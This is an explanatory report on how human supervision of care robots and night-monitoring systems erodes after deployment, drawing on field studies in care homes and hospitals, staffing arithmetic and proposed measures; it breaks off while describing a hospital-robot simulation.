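# How human supervision of care robots and monitoring systems weakens after deployment, and what this means for AI agents in the home

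## What does it mean to supervise a care robot or a monitoring system?

Care robots move, lift, deliver, remind or keep company in places where people need care, and do some of this on their own. Monitoring systems use cameras, radar, bed sensors or wearable devices to watch a person and send alerts to staff or family. Care homes, hospitals and private households use both, partly because the number of older people is growing faster than the number of people available to look after them. In 2019, the European Union had 31 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age. *To Have One Extra Eye* (Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this will rise to 54 by 2060.

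A person, here called the overseer, is supposed to stay in charge of a care robot or monitoring system. The overseer may be a care worker, a relative, a remote operator or the person receiving care. Oversight, or supervision, means that the overseer can notice what the system does, judge it and intervene in time, and actually does so. Supervision is easiest to arrange at installation, when the supplier is on hand and everyone is paying attention. It is harder to find out what happens to supervision months or years later.

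### Kinds of system

A supervisor's work depends on the type of machine. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robots that help with movement and daily activities, service robots that fetch and carry, social robots, remotely operated robots, and sensors that work in the background. Many installations combine several types.

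Lifting robots take a person's weight during a move, such as from bed to wheelchair. Some have no autonomy at all. Resyone Plus, for example, is a motorised bed, half of which detaches to become a wheelchair. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* classes it as a robot but notes that it does not operate autonomously. Operating such a machine is the same activity as supervising it, because the worker positions the person, starts the movement and watches until it ends. This takes time. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, a preliminary study of 22 care staff, robots lengthened the time that staff were active during transfers, although that time fell with each further session. Practice probably explains the fall, but hurrying could also shorten the time, and a time measurement alone cannot distinguish the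 two.

Delivery robots navigate corridors on their own, carrying medicines, equipment and laboratory samples. Staff load them, make sure the right item reaches the right person, and free them when something blocks their path. Staff may not notice a loading mistake until the robot reaches the other end of the building.

Social robots talk, play music, lead exercises and give reminders. A worker still has to choose the activity, notice when a resident is confused or upset, and check whether a reminder worked. This can be more work than staff expect. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) observed a nursing home near Barcelona during its first seven weeks with Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen. A caregiver typed the robot's side of conversations from a distance, dealt with its frequent faults and rephrased residents' questions so that it could process them. One morning she switched it on and went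 to work elsewhere. Within minutes a colleague called her to turn it off, because it was following someone around the room and not responding to commands.

A telepresence robot is a video screen on wheels that a relative or clinician steers remotely. The operator can see where the robot is going, but somebody on site must charge it, retrieve it and judge whether the resident wants the visit. *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents* reports that care facility staff have raised concerns about this extra work and their own lack of skill with the robots.

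A monitoring system runs without anyone's help until it sends an alert. In *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026) counted a product as night-time monitoring only if it alerts staff automatically, which excludes buttons that residents press. By that definition, about 41% of Finnish assisted living units use it. The overseer has to look after the resident with the help of the alerts, and also make sure that the system is on, covers the right part of the room and has suitable settings. This second job is easy to forget because a system that has stopped working may be as quiet as one that has detected nothing.

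### One night alert, from sensor to record

Rönning and colleagues studied a nursing home in a small municipality in east-central Sweden. Each of its 32 apartments has a sensor on the wall, and the care workers carry phones that receive the alerts. Suppose a resident gets out of bed at three in the morning.

Care workers with extra training, called superusers, choose in advance which events set off an alarm for each resident: leaving the bed, leaving the room, lying still for too long, a noise, or an object falling to the floor. These settings go out of date. When one resident began to use a wheelchair as well as a walker, staff had to change them, and at times it was unclear whose job that was.

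The sensor then has to detect the movement. It has blind spots, and staff had to go and look for one resident who disappeared from view while fiddling with his refrigerator. It can also be too sensitive, and one woman set off the alarm by sitting up to scratch her back. Another resident had a cat, and there was concern that the system would mistake the cat jumping off the bed for a fall, or a real fall for the cat.

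If the sensor works, it sends an alert to workers' phones. During the day, ordinary alerts go only to the workers responsible for that group of apartments, but at night all 32 apartments form a single group. A worker has to notice the alert, which staff with poor hearing or eyesight found difficult, and take it seriously. Repeated needless alarms can make workers less responsive, an effect called habituation.

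The worker next opens a remote view, which shows the room as coloured heat shapes or in shades of grey. Often this is enough. Staff described watching a resident go to the bathroom, then going to her apartment if she hadn't returned within three or four minutes. The worker judges the risk from an image designed to conceal personal detail. It shows position and movement, but is much less likely to reveal that someone is frightened or in pain.

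If the worker decides to check on the resident in person, she registers her arrival so that her movements do not trigger the alarm. When she leaves, she must register again and wait long enough at the door. If she forgets, the alarm in that apartment stays off. This is the most troubling weakness in the process because nothing alerts anyone that the alarm is off. The home introduced reminders, and one worker suggested that the registration should expire automatically.

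The last part of supervision is the log, which records the time of the alarm, who received it and who turned it off. The system keeps images only for fall alarms, and deletes them unless someone requests them within 24 hours. Staff valued the log because it showed them which colleague to ask about what had happened. An entry showing that someone turned off an alarm does not by itself establish that anyone went to the resident.

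The staff generally liked the system, reporting calmer shifts, better sleep for residents and fewer false alarms once they had learned to adjust the settings. This evidence comes from interviews with 28 people at one home, and only four of the care workers had worked night shifts.

### Care homes and private homes

In a private home, the same alert would reach a daughter's phone, perhaps in another town. She may be able to look at an image and ring her father. To have him checked in person, she would have to drive there or rely on a neighbour or visiting carer.

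Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare care homes with private households. A care home usually has staff in the building, scheduled rounds, an agreed way to escalate problems, and someone who can reset a device. Regulators and auditors expect it to keep records. A private household relies on relatives, visiting carers and community services, often with long gaps between visits, and has remote technical support or none. Its record-keeping varies, and it is covered mostly by consumer protection law and general privacy and safety law. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a grey zone in which suppliers can sell a product as a lifestyle device even where it influences care.

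Care homes have their own difficulties, such as rotating staff and many residents per worker. But they at least have rounds, colleagues and records that might reveal when supervision weakens.

### What oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to change the system's behavior or its effects (causal power). She must know enough about the situation and her options (epistemic access). She must be able to choose a course of action and carry it through (self-control). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer who is too tired or too drunk to do this. Finally, she must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). In the view of Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together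 amount to moral responsibility, so a worker who lacks any of them is not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the overseer's task, which it divides into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant signs are available and the overseer detects and interprets them correctly. Intervention succeeds if the overseer is able to act and a workable action exists. The paper also counts the surrounding organisation as a factor, including the time and resources it provides.

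For care work, the two accounts come down to five requirements, all of them necessary: information, time, skill, authority to intervene and a reason to use it. Supervision of the Swedish alert can fail on any of them. A blind spot leaves the worker without information. A worker who is helping someone off the floor in one apartment has no time for an alarm from another. A colleague who cannot read the grey image lacks skill, and one who isn't allowed to change the settings lacks authority. After nine pointless alarms, a worker may see little reason to answer the tenth. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

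Their definition also treats oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which an organisation designates someone, trains them and gives them the role. Few families do this. A son who glances at an app between meetings may be the only overseer, but he would hardly meet the definition.

*Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers and researchers have largely ignored the views of nursing staff. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues showed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs and assist with walking. Average ratings were favourable, between about 5.5 and 6.6 on a seven-point scale. In their written answers, participants wanted staff to be able to intervene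 at any time and caregivers to remain responsible for health decisions. Some feared that colleagues would rely on the vital-signs robot and miss signs that call for human judgement, or that trainees would never learn to take the measurements themselves. One pointed out that watching a lifting robot would use up the time it was supposed to save.

These are expectations formed from short videos, but the fear about skills has some support from practice. Väisänen and colleagues surveyed Finnish staff whose pharmacies deliver medicines in machine-packed doses, and several said they were getting worse at identifying the medicines.

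### Erosion, substitution, abandonment and delegation

Suppose the night staff of a care home entered residents' rooms forty times a night in January and fifteen times a night in June. The drop could have several causes.

The managers may have decided that the sensors would replace routine rounds, told staff and families, and changed the care plans. This is openly decided delegation, and whether or not it is wise, somebody can defend it or reverse it. Finnish law allows a version of this. A care unit that uses technology that could replace care work may lower its ratio of staff to residents by up to 0.04, but not below 0.60. Fewer rounds need not mean less care. In the Finnish data, night shifts in units with monitoring included about 45 minutes more direct care than shifts in units without it, but the comparison covered only one week and cannot establish that the technology caused the difference.

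If the home introduced the sensors to support the rounds, and staff now look at the phone instead of making them, this is substitution, because the system has replaced a human check it was meant to assist. By contrast, a home is delegating if it openly installs cameras to replace physical visits at night without disturbing sleep, a use that Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson (2023) describe in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*. The question of substitution has also arisen over Oxevision, a camera system on English psychiatric wards.

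Erosion happens when people gradually supervise less often, less quickly or less carefully without deciding to. For example, a worker who used to open the remote view at once now finishes her paperwork first. One possible cause is automation complacency, or checking a system too little because it has usually been right. Erosion and substitution can occur together, as when workers skip more and more of their rounds until they rely only on the phone.

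When people stop using a system, they no longer need to supervise it, so abandonment is different from a lack of supervision. The Barcelona robot spent most of its later weeks switched off at the back of the dining room, and one resident thought it had got lost. Wright and Danely's *Relatives and Robots* discusses failed attempts to introduce a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a humanoid robot at a Japanese care home where Wright spent seven months.

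### What could be measured

Telling these outcomes apart requires figures from before installation and at several points afterwards, and a record of any policy changes. Five measures would cover most of what is needed.

| Measure | Where the figures could come from | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In-person checks made, against checks planned | Registered visits, care records | Visits that exist only on paper |
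| Time from alert to first look, and to arrival | Alert log | How carefully the worker looked |
| Alerts muted, or closed without a look | Alert log, history of settings | Good reasons for muting, such as a faulty sensor |
| Overrides, when a person stops or corrects the system | Robot or dispenser log | Whether the system made fewer errors or people caught fewer |
| Records that match events | Log compared with sensor data and incident reports | Events that left no trace in either |

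Overrides are the hardest to interpret. If a worker corrects a robot ten times in its first month and twice in its sixth, the robot may have improved or the worker may have stopped checking. Only an independent count of the robot's errors can show which happened.

Studies of care robots seldom collect such figures. *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* is typical in asking caregivers and staff to rate changes in enjoyment, well-being and workload. The telepresence study looked at loneliness, quality of life and the burden on families. These measures are reasonable, but they don't show whether anyone was supervising the machine. Losada-Floriano, Thygesen and colleagues (2026), in *Service Robots as Work Support for Health Personnel in Long-Term Care*, find few studies of how organisations put service robots into use. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that home trials have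 no standard way to report maintenance time, calls for remote support and types of failure. They propose a core set of measures that includes false alarms per resident per day, recovery time after faults, staff workload and how often people mute or pause a device. The set omits in-person checks and the time a worker takes to respond.

Some of the missing figures exist in the log that superusers at the Swedish nursing home used to check response times, but the published study is based only on interviews with staff.

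## What happens to supervision in long field studies of care robots?

Several research teams have spent weeks or months watching care robots in hospitals and care homes. Most of them wanted to know whether staff and residents would accept the robot. They recorded details about supervision largely as a by-product, such as who had to stand beside the robot, who restarted it, and who eventually stopped switching it on.

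In long field studies, care robots often took up so much attention that people gave up on them. If supervision had eroded, staff would instead have watched a robot closely at first and less closely later, while it kept working and still needed watching.

### The work that came with the robot

Wright did seven months of ethnographic fieldwork at a Japanese care home where 37 care staff looked after 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability. The home was introducing three robots: Hug, a lifting device; Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Wright concluded that the robots gave staff more tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised the home's costs.

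Carers strongly resisted Hug before supervision became an issue. They lifted residents by hand, often touching and joking in ways that put both sides at ease, and they called a machine that would take this over disrespectful. Paro, a robotic seal, can require someone to watch the person holding it. Wright cites a case elsewhere in which staff reorganised their routines because people with advanced dementia needed more careful observation when they used it. Staff lacked control over Pepper. The manager was keen for it to sing local songs, but nobody could choose the songs on the trial model.

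A robot had a more specific job at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a Vienna hospital that mainly houses older people with dementia and other cognitive impairments. Twice a week for a month, it accompanied indoor walking groups led by physiotherapists, playing music and setting the pace. Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues (2016), in *Robot deployment in long-term care*, report that the therapists liked the robot's effect on residents, who sang, clapped and danced. One restless woman used the robot as a landmark and stayed closer to the group.

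The therapists wore a marker upside down on a lanyard and held it upright in front of the robot to stop it and open its full menu. Residents saw a simpler screen, and even a single button labelled "continue" confused some of them. About six of the ten participants tried to use the robot, and they needed a therapist's help.

Sometimes the robot stood still for a long time. Designers usually program such robots to stop and let people pass whenever moving might be unsafe, which prevents collisions but can leave a robot stuck in a busy corridor. The therapists then had to attend to the stalled robot while looking after a group of people with severe dementia, and they found the robot more of a burden than a help.

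Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues (2017), in *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*, studied staff reactions at the same hospital through 12 hours of observation, ten interviews and 70 questionnaires. Staff had worked the robot into their daily routines and regarded robots in elder care as inevitable, but they did not want to share their work space with it. The researchers recommended adding signals to make the robot's behaviour easier to predict. Predictability matters for supervision because it is hard to step in before a movement that nobody expects. Twelve hours of observation is too little to show whether staff were watching the robot less at the end than at the beginning.

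*Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. Of the 69 studies it found, 27 relied on researchers, nursing staff or relatives to run the robot sessions. One robot meant to help people take their medicines still required a caregiver, partly because it could not offer them a glass of water.

Only a few of the 69 studies compared sessions with and without staff involvement. Two found better results with less involvement and three found better results with more. These comparisons measured how well the sessions worked, not how much supervision is safe. A singing session might go better if the nurse doesn't take part, but still need a nurse within earshot. The review also provides little evidence about the machines most capable of injuring someone, because 60 of the studies were about social robots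 and Trainum and colleagues excluded devices for transferring people from bed to chair.

### How robots fall out of use

The home near Barcelona that tried out the robot Temi had made one nurse responsible for monitoring it, and six care workers dealt with it on rotating shifts. The roboticists returned only twice after installing it. One of their worries was that the robot could find its way around the dining room only if the furniture stayed put, but this was easy to arrange because residents had assigned seats and fixed mealtimes.

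Conversation went worse. Ramirez-Nethersole found that the robot left nearly all of the residents' questions unanswered and sometimes responded to small talk as if someone had asked for medical or emergency help. When the caregivers were busy elsewhere, the robot went unused for long periods. At the weekly music session, the organiser normally held residents' hands and moved them to the rhythm, but with the robot there she had to stay beside it to operate it, so the home took it out of the session. This was a reasonable decision about care, but it also meant one less occasion when someone had to supervise the robot.

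Temi spent its later weeks at the back of the dining room, which seems to be a fairly common outcome. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, as well as people from robotics companies, and found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using the machines within a few months. He also cites research on Telenoid, a remotely operated robot that staff at Danish care facilities rejected because it took extra time. *Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier interview study in which care staff agreed that Paro was good for residents but stopped using it because there were too few of the robots, staff had little training, cleaning was difficult, and people were afraid of breaking something so expensive.

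A robot that creates all this extra work can fall out of use even in a place with enough staff. *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives* (Ahlin and Mann, 2025) describes a Paro in the dialysis unit of an Austrian hospital, where patients spend about four hours every other day connected to a machine that cleans their blood. The unit was financially stable and its staff were not overworked. Mann observed the unit for 29 days, about seven hours a day, as part of a wider project on the quality of life of people with kidney disease.

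The unit's psychologist had persuaded a drug company to pay for the robot seal. None of the staff reported any training in using it. Before giving it to a patient, nurses had to take a swab to test for antibiotic-resistant bacteria and wait for the result. They then sprayed the seal with disinfectant and put an extra sheet on the bed. The head nurse objected to an artificial animal that imitates feelings, and when the psychologist asked her to offer it to patients, she did so as a joke.

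One patient did take to the robot, a 75-year-old woman whom Ahlin and Mann call Frau Hermann. She brushed its fur during treatment and said she had fallen in love with its eyes. But some nurses told her she didn't need it, other patients in the room shook their heads, and her new partner told her she was not a baby any more. She became embarrassed and gave the robot up. Other people's disapproval was enough to end the sessions, without any fault or staff shortage, and a log of the robot's use would have shown only that they stopped.

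These cases are evidence against the idea that people gradually come to trust any machine they are given. Staff noticed the faults, resented the extra work and acted on both. When a robot fails often and visibly, people keep watching it until they turn it off. Supervision seems more likely to weaken when a machine works well enough to keep.

We therefore cannot tell from the discarded robots how carefully people supervise the ones still in use. The robots still running after a year or two are a selected group that needed little attention or had a staff member devoted to them.

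### Robots that stayed in use

Otaka (2024) interviewed staff at a nursing home in the Tokyo area that had kept a social robot for five years, an unusually long time, and at a second home that had used the same model for about three months. The robot, PALRO, is a humanoid 40 centimetres tall that talks, sings, dances and leads exercises. Nine people took part in group interviews by video link.

Staff at both homes said that residents paid attention to PALRO, enjoyed it and became calmer. Only staff at the five-year home connected these effects with changes in their own work. The chief caregiver there said that residents who normally could not sit still for five minutes would sit calmly for ten. While PALRO talked to one person, he could watch over someone else or direct them to the toilet. He advised colleagues on when to bring out the robot so that they could use the time for other things.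 A manager said that when the other residents were concentrating on PALRO, staff could look after a person with dementia without worrying.

This is a rare account of staff attention after years of use, and it can be read in two ways. Staff may have been moving their attention to whoever needed it most while still watching and listening to the rest. Or no one may have been watching the group around the robot for a while, and staff may have stopped thinking of that as a risk. At the newer home, the care manager mentioned that PALRO could make a resident rise a little from the chair. She did not consider this dangerous, but in a home for frail people, someone should be in a position to see it.

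The chief caregiver recommended the practice openly, so it resembles delegation more than erosion of supervision. The interviews do not establish who was watching the group, or whether that had changed since the first year. The study also compared two homes instead of following one over time, which is weaker evidence of change, and Otaka acknowledges that the robot had succeeded in both. Staff were recalling events from years before, and two of the paper's authors worked for PALRO's manufacturer.

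Acceptance also grew among users of SARA, a Dutch social robot that plays music, videos, quizzes and exercise programmes chosen for each resident. Zuurbier and Smaling (2025), in *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, interviewed seven professionals at two organisations, one for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities. Getting used to the robot took time. Some said it now saved them time and energy, and all seven thought it could do so in future.

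Using SARA well requires judgement each time, because residents react differently. A video of farm animals gradually calmed a former farmer who had been restless all afternoon. At other times the robot made residents with dementia more distressed, which interviewees mostly attributed to the extra stimulation. One resident with an intellectual disability felt obliged to take part and found it stressful. At present a worker wheels SARA into place and starts the programme, so they are likely to see at least the person's first reaction.

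Several of the improvements interviewees proposed would take the worker out of that moment, including remote control, autonomous movement, automatic recognition of residents' emotions, and running the robot 24 hours a day to make it more profitable. Others in the disability organisation thought a robot that moved by itself would be too unpredictable for residents. The interviews took place only once, early in 2024, and covered acceptance, effects and ease of use, so we cannot tell from them whether people who had grown comfortable with SARA were also paying less attention to what it did.

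A telepresence robot used in British Columbia needed much less from staff. For *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 staff at four care homes and a hospital that were using it. In the care homes, the robot stayed in a resident's room for two to twelve months, and relatives could call in and drive it at any hour. At the hospital, staff moved it to the patient's room ten minutes before a scheduled call. One rehabilitation assistant said this took 30 seconds of the morning if everything was running properly.

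The convenience came from letting a relative outside the building see the resident and steer the robot. But a second resident might also be in the room, and staff had worried at first about other people's privacy and about families watching them work. The resident could end a call with a button on the robot's screen, but in practice the relatives ended every call.

Supervision on site depended on a few enthusiasts. At one home, a clinical educator and a supervisor checked the robot when they were on duty. Neither worked at weekends or after hours, and the supervisor said staff who found the robot overwhelming would probably not know what to do. An assistant at another home guessed that 80% of her colleagues did not know how the robot worked. Relatives had trouble steering the robot back to its charging dock, so it might have no power for the next call.

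There is no sign that the other staff had ever supervised the robot more closely, so none of this amounts to erosion. But supervision depended so heavily on one enthusiast that it could drop sharply if that person changed jobs, even if nobody became complacent.

### A patrol robot and its log

Gebellí and Ros (2025), in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, recorded how often alarms were right and how much a robot ran, which interviews can't measure. They worked at a public care centre in Badalona, Spain, on a ward where older patients stay for weeks or months, typically after treatment for orthopaedic problems. Both researchers work for PAL Robotics, which makes the robot. They spent eight months designing its job with the nursing staff and then left it running for seven weeks, with a three-week break for repairs and holidays.

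The robot patrolled rooms that staff selected, stopping in each to look around with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. If it detected someone on the floor, it sent an alarm and a picture to the nurses' phones. It could also report when patients whom staff considered especially vulnerable were out of bed, or when their door was closed and nobody could see in. A nurse handling an alarm pressed a button that silenced it on all the other phones.

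The robot inspected rooms 7,656 times in total and patrolled for an average of 6.7 hours a day, but it often got stuck.

| Reason for alarm | Number | Correct | False | Times staff asked for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Patient out of bed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Closed door | 68 | 28 | 40 | 1 |
| Robot unable to move on | 225 | not applicable | not applicable | 27 |

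The figures for closed doors are uncertain, because staff on some shifts at first confused the buttons for true and false alarms. The figures for falls are clearer, and all 14 fall alarms were false. Three patients fell during the trial, and the robot missed all three falls. Each time, it was idle or in another room. Staff had told the designers that they would put up with false alarms as long as the robot caught every fall.

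The phone app offered to explain each alarm. Staff asked for an explanation in about 12% of cases in which the robot itself had a problem, such as being stuck, and in about 1% of cases in which it reported something about a patient or a door. One participant didn't object to explanations but wasn't interested in them. Staff may have asked more often about robot problems because they needed instructions to free a stuck robot, whereas a nurse who can see that nobody is on the floor already knows what she needs to know. The low rate could also indicate a lack of scrutiny, since supervising a system includes working out why it makes mistakes.

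Changes in understanding are more worrying. In most weeks, staff answered six multiple-choice questions about how the robot behaved and rated their own understanding of it. Before the training session, their ratings roughly matched their test scores. By the tenth week both had risen, but the ratings had risen more, so staff overestimated how well they understood the robot. An overseer who makes this mistake may not realise when to look more closely. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only 31 nurses and nursing assistants, an average of 13.5 answered each week, and only seven completed the last round.

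The changes in how staff used the robot have more than one possible explanation. Staff reported using it less between the first and fourth weeks, when patients from a palliative ward arrived along with unfamiliar and more sceptical staff. By the ninth week, reported use no longer differed significantly from the start. In the last weeks, staff selected fewer rooms for a similar number of patrol hours. Gebellí and Ros suggest that staff had learned to choose the rooms where the risk of falling was high, but staff putting less effort into setting up the patrols could also explain this.

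Gebellí and Ros report that the robot's presence seemed to have a placebo effect on staff and patients despite its poor performance. If people felt safer with a robot that had detected none of the falls, it matters whether nurses still looked into the rooms as often as before, but the study did not measure their rounds.

### Why these studies could miss erosion

Most trials end too early to show how supervision changes over time. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review that reported their length, 37 lasted six months or less, including ten that lasted less than a week, and only one ran for four years. According to Yuan and colleagues, researchers usually started the trial and supplied the robot, so there was often no ordinary use to study after they took it away.

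Even within these limits, responses to a robot can change. Trainum and colleagues found five studies in which the initial benefits for residents shrank or were no longer significant by the end, and seven in which engagement or benefits increased. Staff attention could also change over time, but only 15 of the 69 studies collected any data on staff.

The choice of participants also limits what we can learn from these studies. Ren and colleagues recruited people who were actively involved in introducing the telepresence robot, which leaves out most of the colleagues who supposedly did not know how it worked. SARA's supplier helped to recruit one of the two Dutch organisations, and two of the seven people interviewed there had innovation roles. People who have stopped checking a machine are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it, and may not know that they have stopped. Workers cannot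 easily recall an alert they failed to notice or a visit they did not think of making, although they can describe a faulty robot from memory.

In Barcelona, the ethnographer took over part of the overseer's job. She was at the home about two days a week, and people often expected her to help with the robot and to mediate between it and the residents. Ramirez-Nethersole also warns of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are part of a study. Staff and residents knew this was a pilot project and may have wanted it to succeed.

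The Canadian team was even more active. It held weekly check-ins when staff were available, brought bubble tea to training sessions, gave prizes for answering questions about the robot, and published a newsletter with photographs of staff who used it. These efforts were meant to help staff adopt the robot, and they seem to have worked. They also kept reminding people about the robot, which few care homes could continue to do.

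In Badalona, a researcher sat with each participant while they filled in the questionnaires and thought aloud about their answers. Gebellí and Ros report that this regular observation appeared to influence how staff behaved, but they do not measure the size of the effect. It most likely made staff supervise more carefully, since people who expect questions about a robot next week have a reason to notice what it does. A decline in supervision that would otherwise have begun during the study might then begin only after the researchers leave. Observation could also make staff less careful, as in Barcelona, where they could leave some of the watching to the visitor.

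Logs would help because they can continue between visits. The Badalona software recorded the time and type of each alarm and which member of staff dealt with it. If similar records also included the time of each response, they could show whether the same people became slower over a year. For this to work, somebody would also have to count in-person checks and the events that the robot missed. The best candidates for such a study are machines that have stayed in use after their trials ended, such as the delivery robots that some American hospitals have used for long periods.

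## How does short staffing change who watches the machine?

Care workers supervise a machine in whatever time their other work leaves them. Someone who has fallen, is in pain or needs the toilet rightly comes first. Checking that a sensor still covers the bed, or looking in on a resident whose alarm has been quiet all night, can usually wait. On a busy shift these checks may not get done, although nobody has decided to drop them.

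Hospitals and care homes often buy machines because they cannot find enough staff, so it matters whether a machine gives the remaining staff more spare time or uses up the little they have.

### One night shift in minutes

In an invented example, a care home has 40 residents and two night workers, each on duty for 600 minutes. Every resident needs 25 minutes of planned care during the night, such as turning in bed or help with the toilet. The monitoring system sends 20 alerts, and each takes 4 minutes to handle.

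| | Both workers present | One worker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,200 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Planned care (40 × 25) | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Alerts (20 × 4) | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Time left over | 120 minutes | none (480 minutes short) |

With both workers present, 120 minutes remain, or three minutes per resident. In that time the workers have to fit breaks, paperwork, and all the supervision that goes beyond answering alerts: extra in-person checks, changes to settings, and finding sensors that have stopped working. One fall that occupies both workers for 45 minutes uses up 90 of the 120 minutes.

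Cutting staff time by 10%, from 1,200 to 1,080 minutes, removes all the leftover time. So does adding three minutes of care per resident, or going from 20 alerts to 50, even if most of the extra alerts need no action.

With one worker absent, planned care alone exceeds the available time by 400 minutes. The remaining worker would have to leave out 40% of that care even if she ignored every alert. She will probably depend on the monitoring system more than usual because she cannot be near 40 people at once, but she has no time to check whether it is working. This is substitution, since the system in effect replaces her rounds, though she has little choice.

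In practice, workers do not leave supervision until all their other work is done. They hurry, shorten some of the planned care, and combine tasks, since someone turning a resident in bed can also check whether the sensor has slipped. The arithmetic shows how little spare time there is, but it does not predict how a particular worker would use it.

When a colleague is absent, checks can drop from one night to the next without any change of habit, and they may recover when the colleague returns. But if the rota stays short for months, the monthly figures will look just like erosion. Comparing short-staffed nights with fully staffed ones would help distinguish the two causes. If workers also check less on nights when they have time, lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

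### Delivery robots on busy and quiet wards

Delivery robots clearly show how tasks compete for staff time, because every delivery needs someone to load the robot and someone to unload it. Supervising the robot is a separate job, but staff have to fit it into the same spare minutes, and the person loading or unloading the drawer is often the one who could notice a wrong item.

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) found that staff on different units of a hospital responded in opposite ways to an autonomous delivery robot. Post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborns, made it part of their routine. Staff on medical units resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot took more effort than it saved, and it often broke down in their crowded corridors.

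In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a short summary of the research, Boinot (2010) reports that a maintenance worker on the post-natal unit who did not have to transport patients was always there to load linen onto the robot. Oncology staff often had to stop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. If nobody was there to load the robot, the delivery did not happen.

The robot also announced its arrival regardless of what people were doing. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, one post-natal worker called it "my buddy", while a member of the oncology nursing staff threatened to kick it in the camera, and some staff did kick it.

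The robot was the same, so the difference must come from the units. The units differed in patients, corridors and working habits as well as staffing, and the study cannot separate these influences. It also looked at how people reacted to the robot, and did not measure how carefully they checked what it delivered.

A newer robot had similar problems in Washington State. MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals, introduced a one-armed delivery robot called Moxi in 2023 and had 14 of them in five hospitals at the peak of the trial. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that one of the hospitals, Good Samaritan, had been leaving beds empty because it lacked staff. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse there, said the robot got lost, struggled with lifts and eventually needed a handler to accompany it.

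Lapkin and her colleagues did not trust the robot with blood samples, because a sample that reached the laboratory late would be useless and they would have to take another from a critically ill patient. Supervision worked here because staff saw the risk and kept the robot away from it. They had also been asking for extra nurses to cover their breaks. Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another hospital in the group, did so in August 2025. By then, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost stopped using it.

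These nurses may not be typical. The manufacturer reports almost 100 robots in more than 25 hospital systems, and says MultiCare's early trial helped it improve how the robot uses lifts. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed they still used it, and the others did not reply.

A delivery robot can reduce supervision of patients even when it works perfectly. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that a nurse walking down a corridor may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. A robot on the same errand would miss all three. Care plans don't list these in-person checks, so a hospital may have no figures showing that it has lost them.

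Delivery robots are meant to save nurses time that they can put to better use. Warmbein and Sehn (2025) looked for these time savings on a nuclear medicine ward at a German university hospital. Over seven months, observers periodically followed nurses through their shifts and classified each walk by length. Staff also filled in questionnaires about stress and interruptions.

The first month was the baseline. In the second, patients got a phone app for making requests. From the third month, a robot originally designed as a moving hotel minibar brought them water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes. The work was easy because the patients were medically stable, stayed in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment and had few visitors.

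Across 3,444 recorded walks, Warmbein and Sehn found no direct effect of the app or the robot on how far nurses walked or how stressed they felt. The proportion of short walks rose somewhat. Nurses also had the new task of explaining the technology to patients and setting up the app for them. The researchers observed only one nurse at a time, on a single ward, so they could have missed a modest reduction in walking or stress.

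Until the final month, operators from the robot's manufacturer supervised it whenever it was on the ward, nine or ten hours a day, six days a week. In the final month, they stood by for emergencies. Nurses gained no measurable relief even though the operators did most of the supervising. A hospital that bought the robot without the operators would have to use its own staff for those hours or go without the supervision.

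### A simulation of when robots need help

The timing of a robot's calls for help matters as well as their number. A nurse with ten free minutes at four o'clock cannot use them to unload a robot that arrives at three. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, November 2026) examines this problem using a computer simulation, with no actual robots or staff.

The simulation replayed 33,079 transport requests that a university hospital in Freiburg had recorded over 92 days. The records gave times and routes but not contents, so Siwek and Świetlicka assumed that 40% were for urgent laboratory specimens. They also assumed 62 transporters spread over three shifts, and gave them two robots.

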